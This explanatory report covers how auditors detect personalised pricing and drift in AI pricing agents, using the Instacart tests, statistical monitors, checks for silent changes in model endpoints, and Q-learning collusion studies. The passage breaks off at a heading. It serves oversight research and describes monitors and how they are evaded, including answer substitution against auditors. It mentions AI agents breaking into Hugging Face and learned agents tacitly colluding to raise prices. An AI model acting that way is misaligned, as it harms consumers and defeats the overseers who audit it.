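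Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries. The 7 percent appears to be the average gap between the cheapest and the most expensive basket. A household would therefore pay $1,200 more than another only if it landed in the most expensive group on every trip and the other always landed in the cheapest. The researchers tested each store once, so they could not tell whether shoppers stay in the same group.

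Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data, though it acknowledged that food brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. It said ten retailers ran such tests. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then explained that it copies Target's public prices and adds its own charge. The volunteers' results fit random assignment but don't prove it.

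The findings came out on December 9, 2025. On December 22, Instacart ended all tests of item prices and promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers may still charge different prices at different stores. They and food brands may also keep testing promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart in January 2026 to ask about its algorithmic pricing.

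In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Instacart and eight other companies, including Target, Walmart and Uber, to explain how they set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) points out that a difference in price does not by itself show that a company used a customer's personal data.

### Test accounts that differ in one attribute

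To find out whether a personal attribute affects the price, an auditor can create accounts that differ only in that attribute. One set of accounts might give an age of 25 and another an age of 55. All of them then browse in the same way, and the auditor compares the averages:

effect of age = average price shown at 55 − average price shown at 25

The auditor has to assign the attribute at random and use many accounts in each set, because a single pair of accounts can see different prices by chance. With the Wheat Thins prices above, two shoppers picked at random would see different prices 55 percent of the time, even if the software used no information about them.

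Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this for posts instead of prices, using 1,120 accounts on the social network X. They wrote 14 fictional characters and gave each one 80 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o, read every post in character and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. For each character, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 had a different age, gender or location.

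On average across all characters, changing the profile had almost no measurable effect on the posts X showed. For individual characters, however, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, and in different directions. A pricing agent could produce the same pattern by charging older customers more in one town and less in another, and an auditor who looked only at the overall average would miss it.

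The main source of error is that the accounts are artificial. A new account has no purchase history, and pricing software may respond to that. Some attributes are also uncertain because the platform infers them. X does not ask for a user's gender, so Morosini and colleagues could only suggest one through the display name. If changing the name has no effect, X may be ignoring gender or may never have inferred it.

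Platforms' terms of service often prohibit fake accounts and automated collection. A company that detects either can block it, which leaves gaps in the data. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a US federal judge held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main federal computer-crime law. Morosini and colleagues cite the case as allowing researchers to break such terms, but the ruling was narrower than that, and a company can still sue for breach of contract. Volunteers who use their own accounts and copy prices by hand run less of this risk.

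### Records donated by customers and workers

Some offers never appear on a public page. According to Fortune (2026), the FTC found in January 2025 that companies supplying pricing tools could use a shopper's precise location, browser history and mouse movements to help retailers tailor prices or promotions. A price-collecting program cannot collect a coupon sent to one customer's phone, and a test account may never qualify for it. The auditor has to get the record from someone who received the offer.

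People can donate receipts, order histories or the personal data that a company holds about them to an auditor. In the EU and the UK, they have a legal right to request a copy of that data, and the company has to respond even if it would refuse a researcher. The auditor removes names, matches the records and compares them for the same people over time.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this method to study how Uber pays its drivers in the UK. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on drivers' behalf, and obtained records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. In February 2023, Uber began introducing "dynamic" pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and counting time spent waiting for trips, fell from £22.20 in the year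 before to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, but its median share rose to 29 percent. Uber took more from some trips and less from others, and lost money on a few. A monitor that tracked only the average would have recorded no change.

Donated records have two main weaknesses. The first is that drivers choose whether to donate, and those with a grievance may be more likely to. The second is that the firm writes the files. For a year from February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare seemed to contain something else, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share for that period. An auditor who missed the switch would have mistaken it for a change in pay.

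The same problem may affect another of the study's results. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, a model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023, while one trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023. The −54 may therefore be partly due to a fault in the 2022 data, which makes it weaker evidence of a new pay rule. Binns and colleagues also caution that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

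Donated records can also suggest what an agent responds to. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ranks features by how well they predict decisions already on file, without querying the system again. The ranking doesn't show which features caused the decisions. If a shop sends coupons to new customers and new customers tend to be young, age will predict who gets a coupon even if the software has no record of anyone's age.

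### Why one snapshot cannot establish drift

In the Instacart test, people saw different prices at the same moment, but drift is a change over time. Two snapshots are not enough to detect it if each comes from a single shopper. Someone who saw Wheat Thins at $3.99 one week and $4.89 the next would record a 23 percent increase, although the software might have been drawing from the same four prices throughout. The average price across all shoppers was about $4.73, and the average for 40 randomly chosen shoppers would usually fall within nine cents of that.

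The average price and the spread can also move in opposite directions. If Instacart ended the test by charging everyone $4.89, the price differences between shoppers would disappear, but the average price would rise by more than 3 percent.

A sounder design is a panel, in which the auditor repeatedly checks the prices of the same products from the same accounts. For example, the auditor could use 40 accounts to check the prices of 20 products at each store every Tuesday at 10:00 for six months. The auditor would add new accounts each month, because an account that browses for half a year without buying anything becomes unlike a typical customer's.

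| What could mislead the auditor | Control |
|---|---|
| Stock | Record availability, and compare only products on sale in both periods |
| Place | Use the same store and in-store pick-up |
| Time | Use the same weekday and hour, and mark holidays |
| Promotions | Record the original price, the discount and the final price separately |
| Wholesale costs | Price the same products at stores that do not use the agent |

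Recording promotions separately from final prices matters because shoppers can see different discounts on an item even when the final price is the same. In the Instacart test, every shopper at one Safeway saw the same ketchup priced at $4.99, but the crossed-out price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

The auditor can then subtract the price change at the comparison stores:

unexplained change = (agent's price after − before) − (comparison price after − before)

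Suppose the price of the basket rises from $100 to $106 at the agent's stores and from $98 to $102 at the comparison stores. The $4 increase at the comparison stores probably reflects costs that all the stores share, which leaves $2 of the $6 increase at the agent's stores unexplained. The comparison stores should be in another city, because stores that compete with the agent's might follow its price increase and hide part of the change.

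The remaining $2 could still be the agent's old response to a local rival raising its prices. To isolate a changed policy, the auditor has to compare weeks before and after in which local rivals charged the same prices and the same products were in stock. If the $2 remains, a changed policy is the most likely explanation, though it could also reflect a local cost that outsiders can't see. The auditor also has to know which stores use the agent, which firms don't always disclose.

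### How much an auditor gains from access

Auditors often have to negotiate for access to anything beyond a system's outputs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes those terms and measures what an auditor gains from more access and whether other resources can replace it.

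Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, the intermediate values it computes between input and answer. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

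The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to detect when a developer had secretly submitted the model's answer to a different question. The third was to detect lies by four large language models. For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

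| Task | More queries | Larger auditing network | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a gap between groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect substituted answers | Little gain beyond about 100 | Little gain | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detect lies | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |

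In lie detection, access to a model's hidden layers could replace a large amount of data. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on.

None of the audited models set prices, and those in the first two tasks were small classifiers trained on artificial data. Still, the first task resembles a price audit, since both compare averages of a system's outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether two groups pay different prices would probably learn more by collecting additional prices than by inspecting the software.

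The second task is closer to a firm that recognises an auditor and shows it the price meant for someone else. An auditor that saw only the answers could do no better than guess, however many queries it made, because each substituted answer was plausible on its own. The experiment gave the auditor no second source to check against, but in a real market it can compare the prices shown to its own accounts with receipts that ordinary customers donate from the same store and hour. A persistent gap would show that the software treats the auditor's accounts differently, though perhaps only because they are new.

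## How is real drift told apart from ordinary variation?

The numbers in a log or a panel of prices vary even if the agent's policy stays the same. To decide whether a change is drift, an investigator picks a measure of behaviour, fixes a baseline, compares new data with it and sets a threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches drift earlier but produces more false alarms.

### Choosing a measure and a baseline

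For a pricing agent, the markup (the price minus the unit cost) is a convenient measure because it excludes most of the effect of a change in costs. When the unit cost rose to 1.20 in the earlier example, the price rose by 18 cents, but the markup fell only from 47 to 45 cents.

Ordinary variation is harder to summarise for agents that work through a chain of steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a review of 240 testing practices, points out that each output becomes the next input, so variation behaves differently along a chain than in a single answer. For example, an agent that takes its usual option 95 percent of the time at each step will follow its usual path through all ten steps in about 60 percent of runs. Investigators therefore have to measure how much whole runs vary. An agent's notes can also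 change its behaviour between releases, so a baseline needs dates as well as a version number.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Suppose that an agent's daily markup averaged 47 cents over an approved period, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a day's markup from the average) of 2 cents. A single day at 49 cents means nothing, because the agent often charged that much before. Thirty such days in a row mean a good deal. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small deviations until chance can no longer plausibly explain them:

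z(t) = (markup on day t − baseline average) ÷ baseline standard deviation

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5), with an alarm when S(t) is above 5

In the following example, an update after day 4 raises the agent's average markup to 49 cents, a shift of one standard deviation.

| Day | Markup (cents) | z | z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
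| 3 | 47.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 45.8 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 48.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 50.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 47.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 50.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 48.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 50.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.2 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the ninth day after the update, though no single day is unusual. Even the highest markup, 50.6 cents, is within two standard deviations of the baseline average.

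The 0.5 in the formula is an allowance for ordinary variation. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting it to half the shift to be detected quickly, measured in standard deviations. If the agent has not changed, z averages 0, so the sum tends to fall by 0.5 a day until it reaches zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum tends to rise by 0.5 a day and takes about ten days to reach 5.

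Tables from the statistical-software company SAS give an average delay of 10.4 periods in detecting that shift. An unchanged agent sets off a false alarm once in 931 periods on average. The textbook's figure of one in 465 is for a two-sided chart, which runs a second sum to catch decreases. A competition authority might need only the upward sum, while a firm would usually want both.

The obvious alternative is to raise an alarm whenever a single day falls more than three standard deviations from the baseline average. JMP Community, a site for users of the statistics program JMP, compares this rule with the two-sided cumulative-sum chart. The changes in cents in the table below come from applying its figures to the example.

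| Lasting change in markup | Average wait, cumulative-sum chart | Average wait, single-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 days | 370 days |
| 0.5 cents | 139 days | 281 days |
| 1 cent | 38 days | 155 days |
| 2 cents | 10.4 days | 44 days |
| 4 cents | 4.0 days | 6.3 days |
| 6 cents | 2.6 days | 2.0 days |

The cumulative-sum chart detects small changes much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly. But it still takes over four months on average to detect a change of half a cent, so the agent may have changed even if there has been no alarm.

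These figures assume that the investigator knows the true baseline average. An average estimated from 16 days is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that much, normal days look slightly high, and the upward sum gives a false alarm every 142 days instead of every 931.

The figures also assume that each day varies independently of the last, but unusually high or low prices tend to persist. If half of each day's deviation persists into the next, false alarms become more than ten times as frequent. One remedy is to forecast each day's markup from the previous day's and chart the forecast errors. This slows detection, because a forecast based on yesterday's higher price already includes part of the change. Another remedy is to run the chart over a long stretch of old data in which nothing changed, and raise the threshold until alarms are rare enough.

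### A thousand agents at once

An authority that watches many agents will get some alarms by chance alone. A two-sided chart gives a false alarm once every 465 observations on average, so 1,000 unchanged agents, each observed once a day, would produce about two false alarms a day. Upward-only charts would produce about one. The SAS tables also show how a different threshold would affect the two-sided charts.

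| Threshold | False alarms a day among 1,000 agents | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation | Delay for half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 8.4 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 2.1 | 10.4 days | 38 days |
| 6 | 0.8 | 12.4 days | 51 days |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes nearly two thirds of the false alarms and delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two days. Whether that removes enough of them depends on how often agents drift. If each of the 1,000 agents drifted once every five years, a threshold of 5 would produce about four false alarms for every real one.

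An authority can also investigate an alarm before stopping the agent. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a two-stage response for agents at financial firms. When an agent's score passes the threshold, a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. The firm suspends the agent only if the score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or the first flag lasts too long.

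### Behaviour that is not a single number

An agent can keep the same average markup and still work differently, for example by looking up rivals' prices less often and changing its own price more often. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, condenses such a change into one number:

divergence = sum over all tools of: new share × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose that during the baseline period, 50 percent of the agent's tool calls looked up rivals' prices, 30 percent checked stock and 20 percent changed a price. In the new data the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or 0.032.

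The divergence is zero when the shares are identical, but a sample of calls almost never matches the baseline exactly. If the calls are independent and the baseline shares are well established, a sample of 100 new calls from an unchanged agent will have a divergence above 0.030 about 5 percent of the time, so a result of 0.032 is borderline. With 1,000 calls, this 5 percent limit falls to 0.003, and 0.032 would clearly indicate a change. With a million calls, it falls to 0.000003, which almost any real agent would exceed, so the investigator also has to decide how large a change is worth pursuing.

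The divergence is infinite if the agent uses a tool that never appeared in the baseline, so analysts usually add a small number to every tool's count before calculating it. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) use this measure to build a monitor for tool calls and transaction outcomes, but leave quantitative testing of the monitor to later work.

Written answers need a different method, because a language model seldom writes the same text twice. A two-sample test checks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. One kind, the permutation test, compares the actual grouping of the answers with every other possible grouping. Suppose three old answers contain 40, 42 and 45 words, and three new ones contain 51, 55 and 58. The six answers can be divided into a first and a second group of three in 20 ways, and only the actual division makes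 the second group this much longer. If nothing had changed, such a result would occur one time in 20.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, apply the same idea to the content of answers. Their program sends a model a fixed set of prompts, with 800 requests in total, and converts each short answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance:

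energy distance = 2 × average distance between old and new answers − average distance among old answers − average distance among new answers

If the model has not changed, the terms roughly cancel. The program adds up the distances for all prompts. It then shuffles the old and new answers many times to see how often a total at least as large arises by chance.

The drift threshold has to be set using the same sample sizes that the monitor compares in use. Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor compares the average of 100 recent embeddings with the average of 500 baseline embeddings. Splitting the 500 into two halves of 250 and measuring the distance between them gives a threshold that is too low, because chance variation is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in that split, but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in actual use. In their simulation, a monitor with this threshold flagged about 90 percent of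 unchanged agents in the highest risk group, instead of the intended 5 percent. Setting the threshold with random samples of 500 and 100 solved the problem.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An analyst who runs a separate 5 percent test every day for a month has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests control that risk over the whole monitoring period.

One kind of test works like a series of fair bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. Suppose an agent used to charge 1.60 in 10 percent of its decisions, and the analyst suspects that the rate has risen to 20 percent. The analyst starts with a score of 1. Each time the agent charges 1.60, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2. Each time it charges something else, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.80 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.89.

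If the rate is still 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the analyst checks it. Statisticians call a score with this guarantee an e-value. If the rate has risen to 20 percent, the score passes 20 after about 75 decisions on average. The earlier figure of 200 decisions from each period is higher because that investigator also had to estimate the old rate.

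The drawback is that the score shrinks while the agent is unchanged. After 200 decisions it is typically below 0.001, and if the agent then changes, the score takes roughly 165 additional decisions to recover. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this because its sum cannot fall below zero. For normally distributed data, the chart adds z − 0.5 at each step, which is the logarithm of the score's multiplier for a shift of one standard deviation. The chart therefore tracks the logarithm of the same score, but resets to zero whenever it would become negative. This shortens the delay in detecting a change, but it also means that an unchanged agent will eventually trigger a false alarm.

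Leshin and colleagues use e-values to combine the results of successive checks. To test the method, they ran models on their own server, checked them every hour and changed one thing at a time. The next check raised an alarm when they replaced the model with one from another family, upgraded its version, switched the software that ran it or reduced its numerical precision. When they lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, from 0.7 to 0.6, the method took 18 checks to detect the change.

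### Silent changes behind a model's interface

A firm that builds an agent on an outside provider's language model sends its requests to an endpoint, the address where the provider runs the model. The provider can change the model or the machines behind that address without telling anyone.

Changes in commercial models drew wide attention in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 to 2 percent. Critics pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no" would have produced the same result. A revised test that included non-primes still showed a fall, from 84 to 51 percent. The researchers had also counted code as a failure unless it ran exactly as the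 model returned it, and the June version often added formatting marks that stopped its code from running. The model's behaviour had clearly changed, but the original scores greatly exaggerated the loss of ability.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the March and June models were openly different versions, so the comparison did not look for silent changes. Model equality testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published in 2025, can look for such changes. It runs a two-sample test on answers from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two different times. The researchers found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original models.

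Model equality testing needs a lot of text, and Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks of one endpoint would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Their own method would cost 14 cents. It sends the letter "x" and requests a one-token reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate between requests, but their averages are steady enough to reveal very small changes in the model. In a test on 290 slightly altered models, the method had a 0.92 chance of rating an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, compared with 0.67 for model equality testing. However, only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, return these probabilities.

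The team then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download and run them. The researchers had no independent record of what had actually changed. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

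*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes in models behind endpoints that return only text. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely, and a tiny change in the model can alter which one appears. The researchers find these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods. To show why detecting changes matters, they cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

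An alarm alone is not enough to identify its cause. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint never set off an alarm, while DeepInfra's set one off at nearly every check. DeepInfra may not have been changing anything deliberately. A single check is a poor baseline if answers vary more from hour to hour than within one check, perhaps because requests go to different machines. In December, the monitor flagged another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a breakdown.

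All these methods use their own prompts, so they do not measure what a retailer's agent does. Different hardware might slightly alter a model's probabilities without changing any prices. A retailer could also rewrite its agent's instructions and double its markup while the endpoint stayed the same.

### Evidence on agents themselves

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated 847 workflows in which several language-model agents work together. Task success was 87.3 percent in stable systems and 50.6 percent in those that had drifted, a relative fall of 42 percent. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how often or how far deployed agents drift.

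The comparison is also partly circular. Rath combined 12 measures into a stability index, then compared systems scoring below 0.70 with those scoring above 0.85. Because one of the 12 measures is how often a person had to intervene, we would expect more interventions in the low-scoring systems, where people intervened three times as often. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the 42 percent figure under the heading "Anchoring to observed data" and use it to argue that agents can become unsafe within hundreds of operations.

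Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their monitor on 17 simulated agents, using random vectors in place of embeddings of real reasoning. They shifted the vectors of seven agents, and the monitor flagged all seven and none of the other ten. The shifted agents scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, so the test confirms that the calculation works when the drift is large but provides little evidence about slight or gradual drift.

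Some projects measure working systems repeatedly. Leshin and colleagues mention a public tracker of Claude Code's performance over time, but note that such evaluations are expensive. DailyBench tested five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Repeating a fixed set of tasks can reveal a change in the model or its settings, but would probably miss a change caused by the notes an agent has built up at one firm. For pricing agents, researchers look for lasting breaks in public fuel prices, which provide years of data from real use.

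### A baseline that moves with the agent

Many monitors compare new data with a recent average, so they adapt to seasons and other harmless changes, but also to slow drift. If the agent that raises its price by one cent a month for 23 months has constant costs, today's markup is only about half a cent, or a quarter of a standard deviation, above its average over the previous 30 days, because that average lags about half a month behind. This is less than the allowance of 0.5 in the cumulative-sum formula, so the sum keeps returning to zero.

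Based on the SAS figures, the upward chart would go off roughly every 140 days, or about five times in 23 months. Each time, the investigator would find a markup half a cent above the previous month's average and probably dismiss the alarm as false. With the original baseline, the alarm would probably go off within two months, when the price had risen about two cents.

The hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues compare each day's data with the day before, which suits sudden changes but would probably miss gradual ones. Leshin and colleagues keep the baseline fixed until an alarm, then adopt the latest data as the new one. But if nobody investigates the alarms, the baseline can rise step by step along with the agent's behaviour.

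Resetting the baseline after a change of model can also hide drift. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend suspending an agent when its provider releases a new version of the underlying model, discarding the old baseline and building another. This makes sense for embeddings of reasoning, because the new model may express the same reasoning in different words. But a markup of 47 cents means the same under any model, and discarding the baseline for markups would hide any price increase that came with the update. It is safest to keep two baselines, a recent one to catch sudden changes and the originally approved one to catch accumulated drift.

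### A changed market mistaken for a changed agent

In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues cite research that describes detecting "data-only" changes, in which the inputs shift, as one of the first challenges of monitoring. Suppose an agent charges 1.47 when its rival's price is low and 1.60 when it is high. If the rival's price is high on 20 percent of days during the baseline period and on 60 percent later, the agent's average price rises from 1.496 to 1.548 even though its policy is the same.

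If the log contains the rival's prices, the investigator can separate the two causes:

change due to the market = sum over situations of: (new share of days − old share) × old price

change due to the agent = sum over situations of: new share of days × (new price − old price)

Now suppose that an update also makes the agent charge 1.62 when the rival's price is high.

| Rival's price | Old share of days | New share of days | Agent's old price | Agent's new price |
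|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 percent | 40 percent | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| High | 20 percent | 60 percent | 1.60 | 1.62 |

The average price rises by 6.4 cents, from 1.496 to 1.560. The market accounts for 5.2 cents of this and the agent's new policy for 1.2. For continuous monitoring, the investigator can chart the gap between each price and the price the old policy would have set in the same situation, so that an ordinary response to the rival adds nothing to the sum.

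This calculation works only for situations that occurred in both periods. If the rival had never charged a high price before the update, the log would not show how the old agent would have responded to one. The calculation also works only if the log includes the inputs the agent responds to. An agent that responds to a rival's stock levels will seem to have changed its policy if those levels change and the log omits them.

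The rival's prices may also depend on the agent. The rival may charge high prices more often because it has learned that the agent will follow. The calculation would still attribute the 5.2 cents to the market, even though the agent's own policy helped cause them. The investigator would need the rival's records as well to check whether this happened.

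## How do learned pricing agents come to charge more, and how does it show in prices?

Economists have studied tacit collusion between pricing agents most closely with Q-learning, in which an agent sets prices from a table of learned values.

### How a Q-learning agent sets a price

In the baseline experiment of Calvano and colleagues, two pricing agents each choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remember only the previous round's two prices. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Each agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price, or 3,375 entries. Each entry is the agent's estimate of its total future profit if it charges that price in that situation, with each round's profit counting 5 percent less than the previous round's.

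In every round the agent goes through the same steps:

1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random.
3. It sees its profit and the new situation.
4. It revises the one entry it has just used.

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × highest entry in the new situation)

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round, and the agent tries 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.78. The agent earns 35.2 instead of the 32.3 it would have earned at 1.78. If the old entry for 1.66 was 600 and the highest entry in the new situation is 610, the new entry is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (35.2 + 0.95 × 610), or about 602. Earning 32.3 in every round forever is worth 646 on the same scale. An agent whose entry for 1.78 is near 646 will therefore go back to 1.78, because the extra 2.9 in one round is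 small next to the lower later profits reflected in its entry for 1.66.

The random choices, known as exploration, become rarer over time. In the main experiment, the agent chooses at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2 percent after a million.

### Two learners in one market

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and stopped each one when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took from about 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how quickly exploration faded. The average collusion index, measured on profits, was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings, and fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

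To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, then let both agents follow their own policies again. If both had been charging 1.78 and one dropped to 1.66, the other typically cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round. The first agent cut further, to about 1.58. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first agent's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

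Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting. Their other results support this. Agents without memory, which cannot respond to a rival's last price, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When the researchers weighted the next round's profit at 35 percent of current profit, instead of 95 percent, the index fell to 0.16. Rounding to the 15 available prices could account for about 0.12 of that 0.16.

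### Punishment, or cuts that nobody tried?

The rival explanation is poor exploration. A Q-learning agent updates its value estimate for a price only when it charges that price. Once exploration has faded, the agent no longer tries most price cuts, so it cannot learn that one of them would be more profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin traced seemingly collusive prices to this cause in 2023. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues showed that policies that don't amount to a punishment scheme can also produce a price cut followed by a gradual return, and argued that a proper test would have to check every possible deviation.

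The two explanations differ on whether an agent could profit by deviating from the high price. If punishment sustains that price, no deviation should be profitable, however well planned. If the agents have merely stopped exploring, some deviation should be profitable, although neither agent has found it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, switched off learning, and calculated each agent's most profitable plan against its rival's fixed strategy.

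Forcing an agent to cut its price for one round lost it money in 92 percent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. On average the agent gained 3.5 in that round and lost 20.8 afterwards. But the best plan would have raised an agent's long-run profit by 17.5 percent on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following their best plan. A forced cut can lose money even when a better plan exists, because the agent goes straight back to its old policy after the cut, whereas an agent that plans its deviation can allow for the rival's predictable response.

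A forced price increase produced a similar response. When one agent raised its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its own from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. This cut is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting, though a rule could punish any departure from the usual price. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so these pairs would have returned to high prices after any disturbance.

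Calvano and colleagues had seen almost the same thing in 92 percent of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the agents restart cooperation. After a small cut, to 1.74 for instance, both prices fell to about 1.55 before recovering. They argued that a system simply drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away. This is a fair objection, but table entries that an agent has rarely revised can produce almost any price for a few rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices returned to their original level in 70 percent of trials even when the tables were filled with random numbers.

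The two teams also disagree about how close the agents come to their best policy. Calvano and colleagues reported that in half of their sessions neither agent could do better against the other, and that the average loss was only 0.2 percent of profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this check covered only single price changes, not whole plans, but Calvano's team describes it as a comparison with the best response. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under Calvano's stopping rule, the possible gain from switching to the best policy fell from 17.5 to 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, but even a 10.4 percent gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment alone keeps prices high.

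What would bring prices down depends on why the agents charge more. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning agents with enough random exploration did not collude. In Calvano's experiments, longer exploration tended to raise the index slightly, but exploration always died out eventually. An outside analyst cannot determine the explanation from market prices, because the test requires access to the agents.

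### Evidence from German petrol stations

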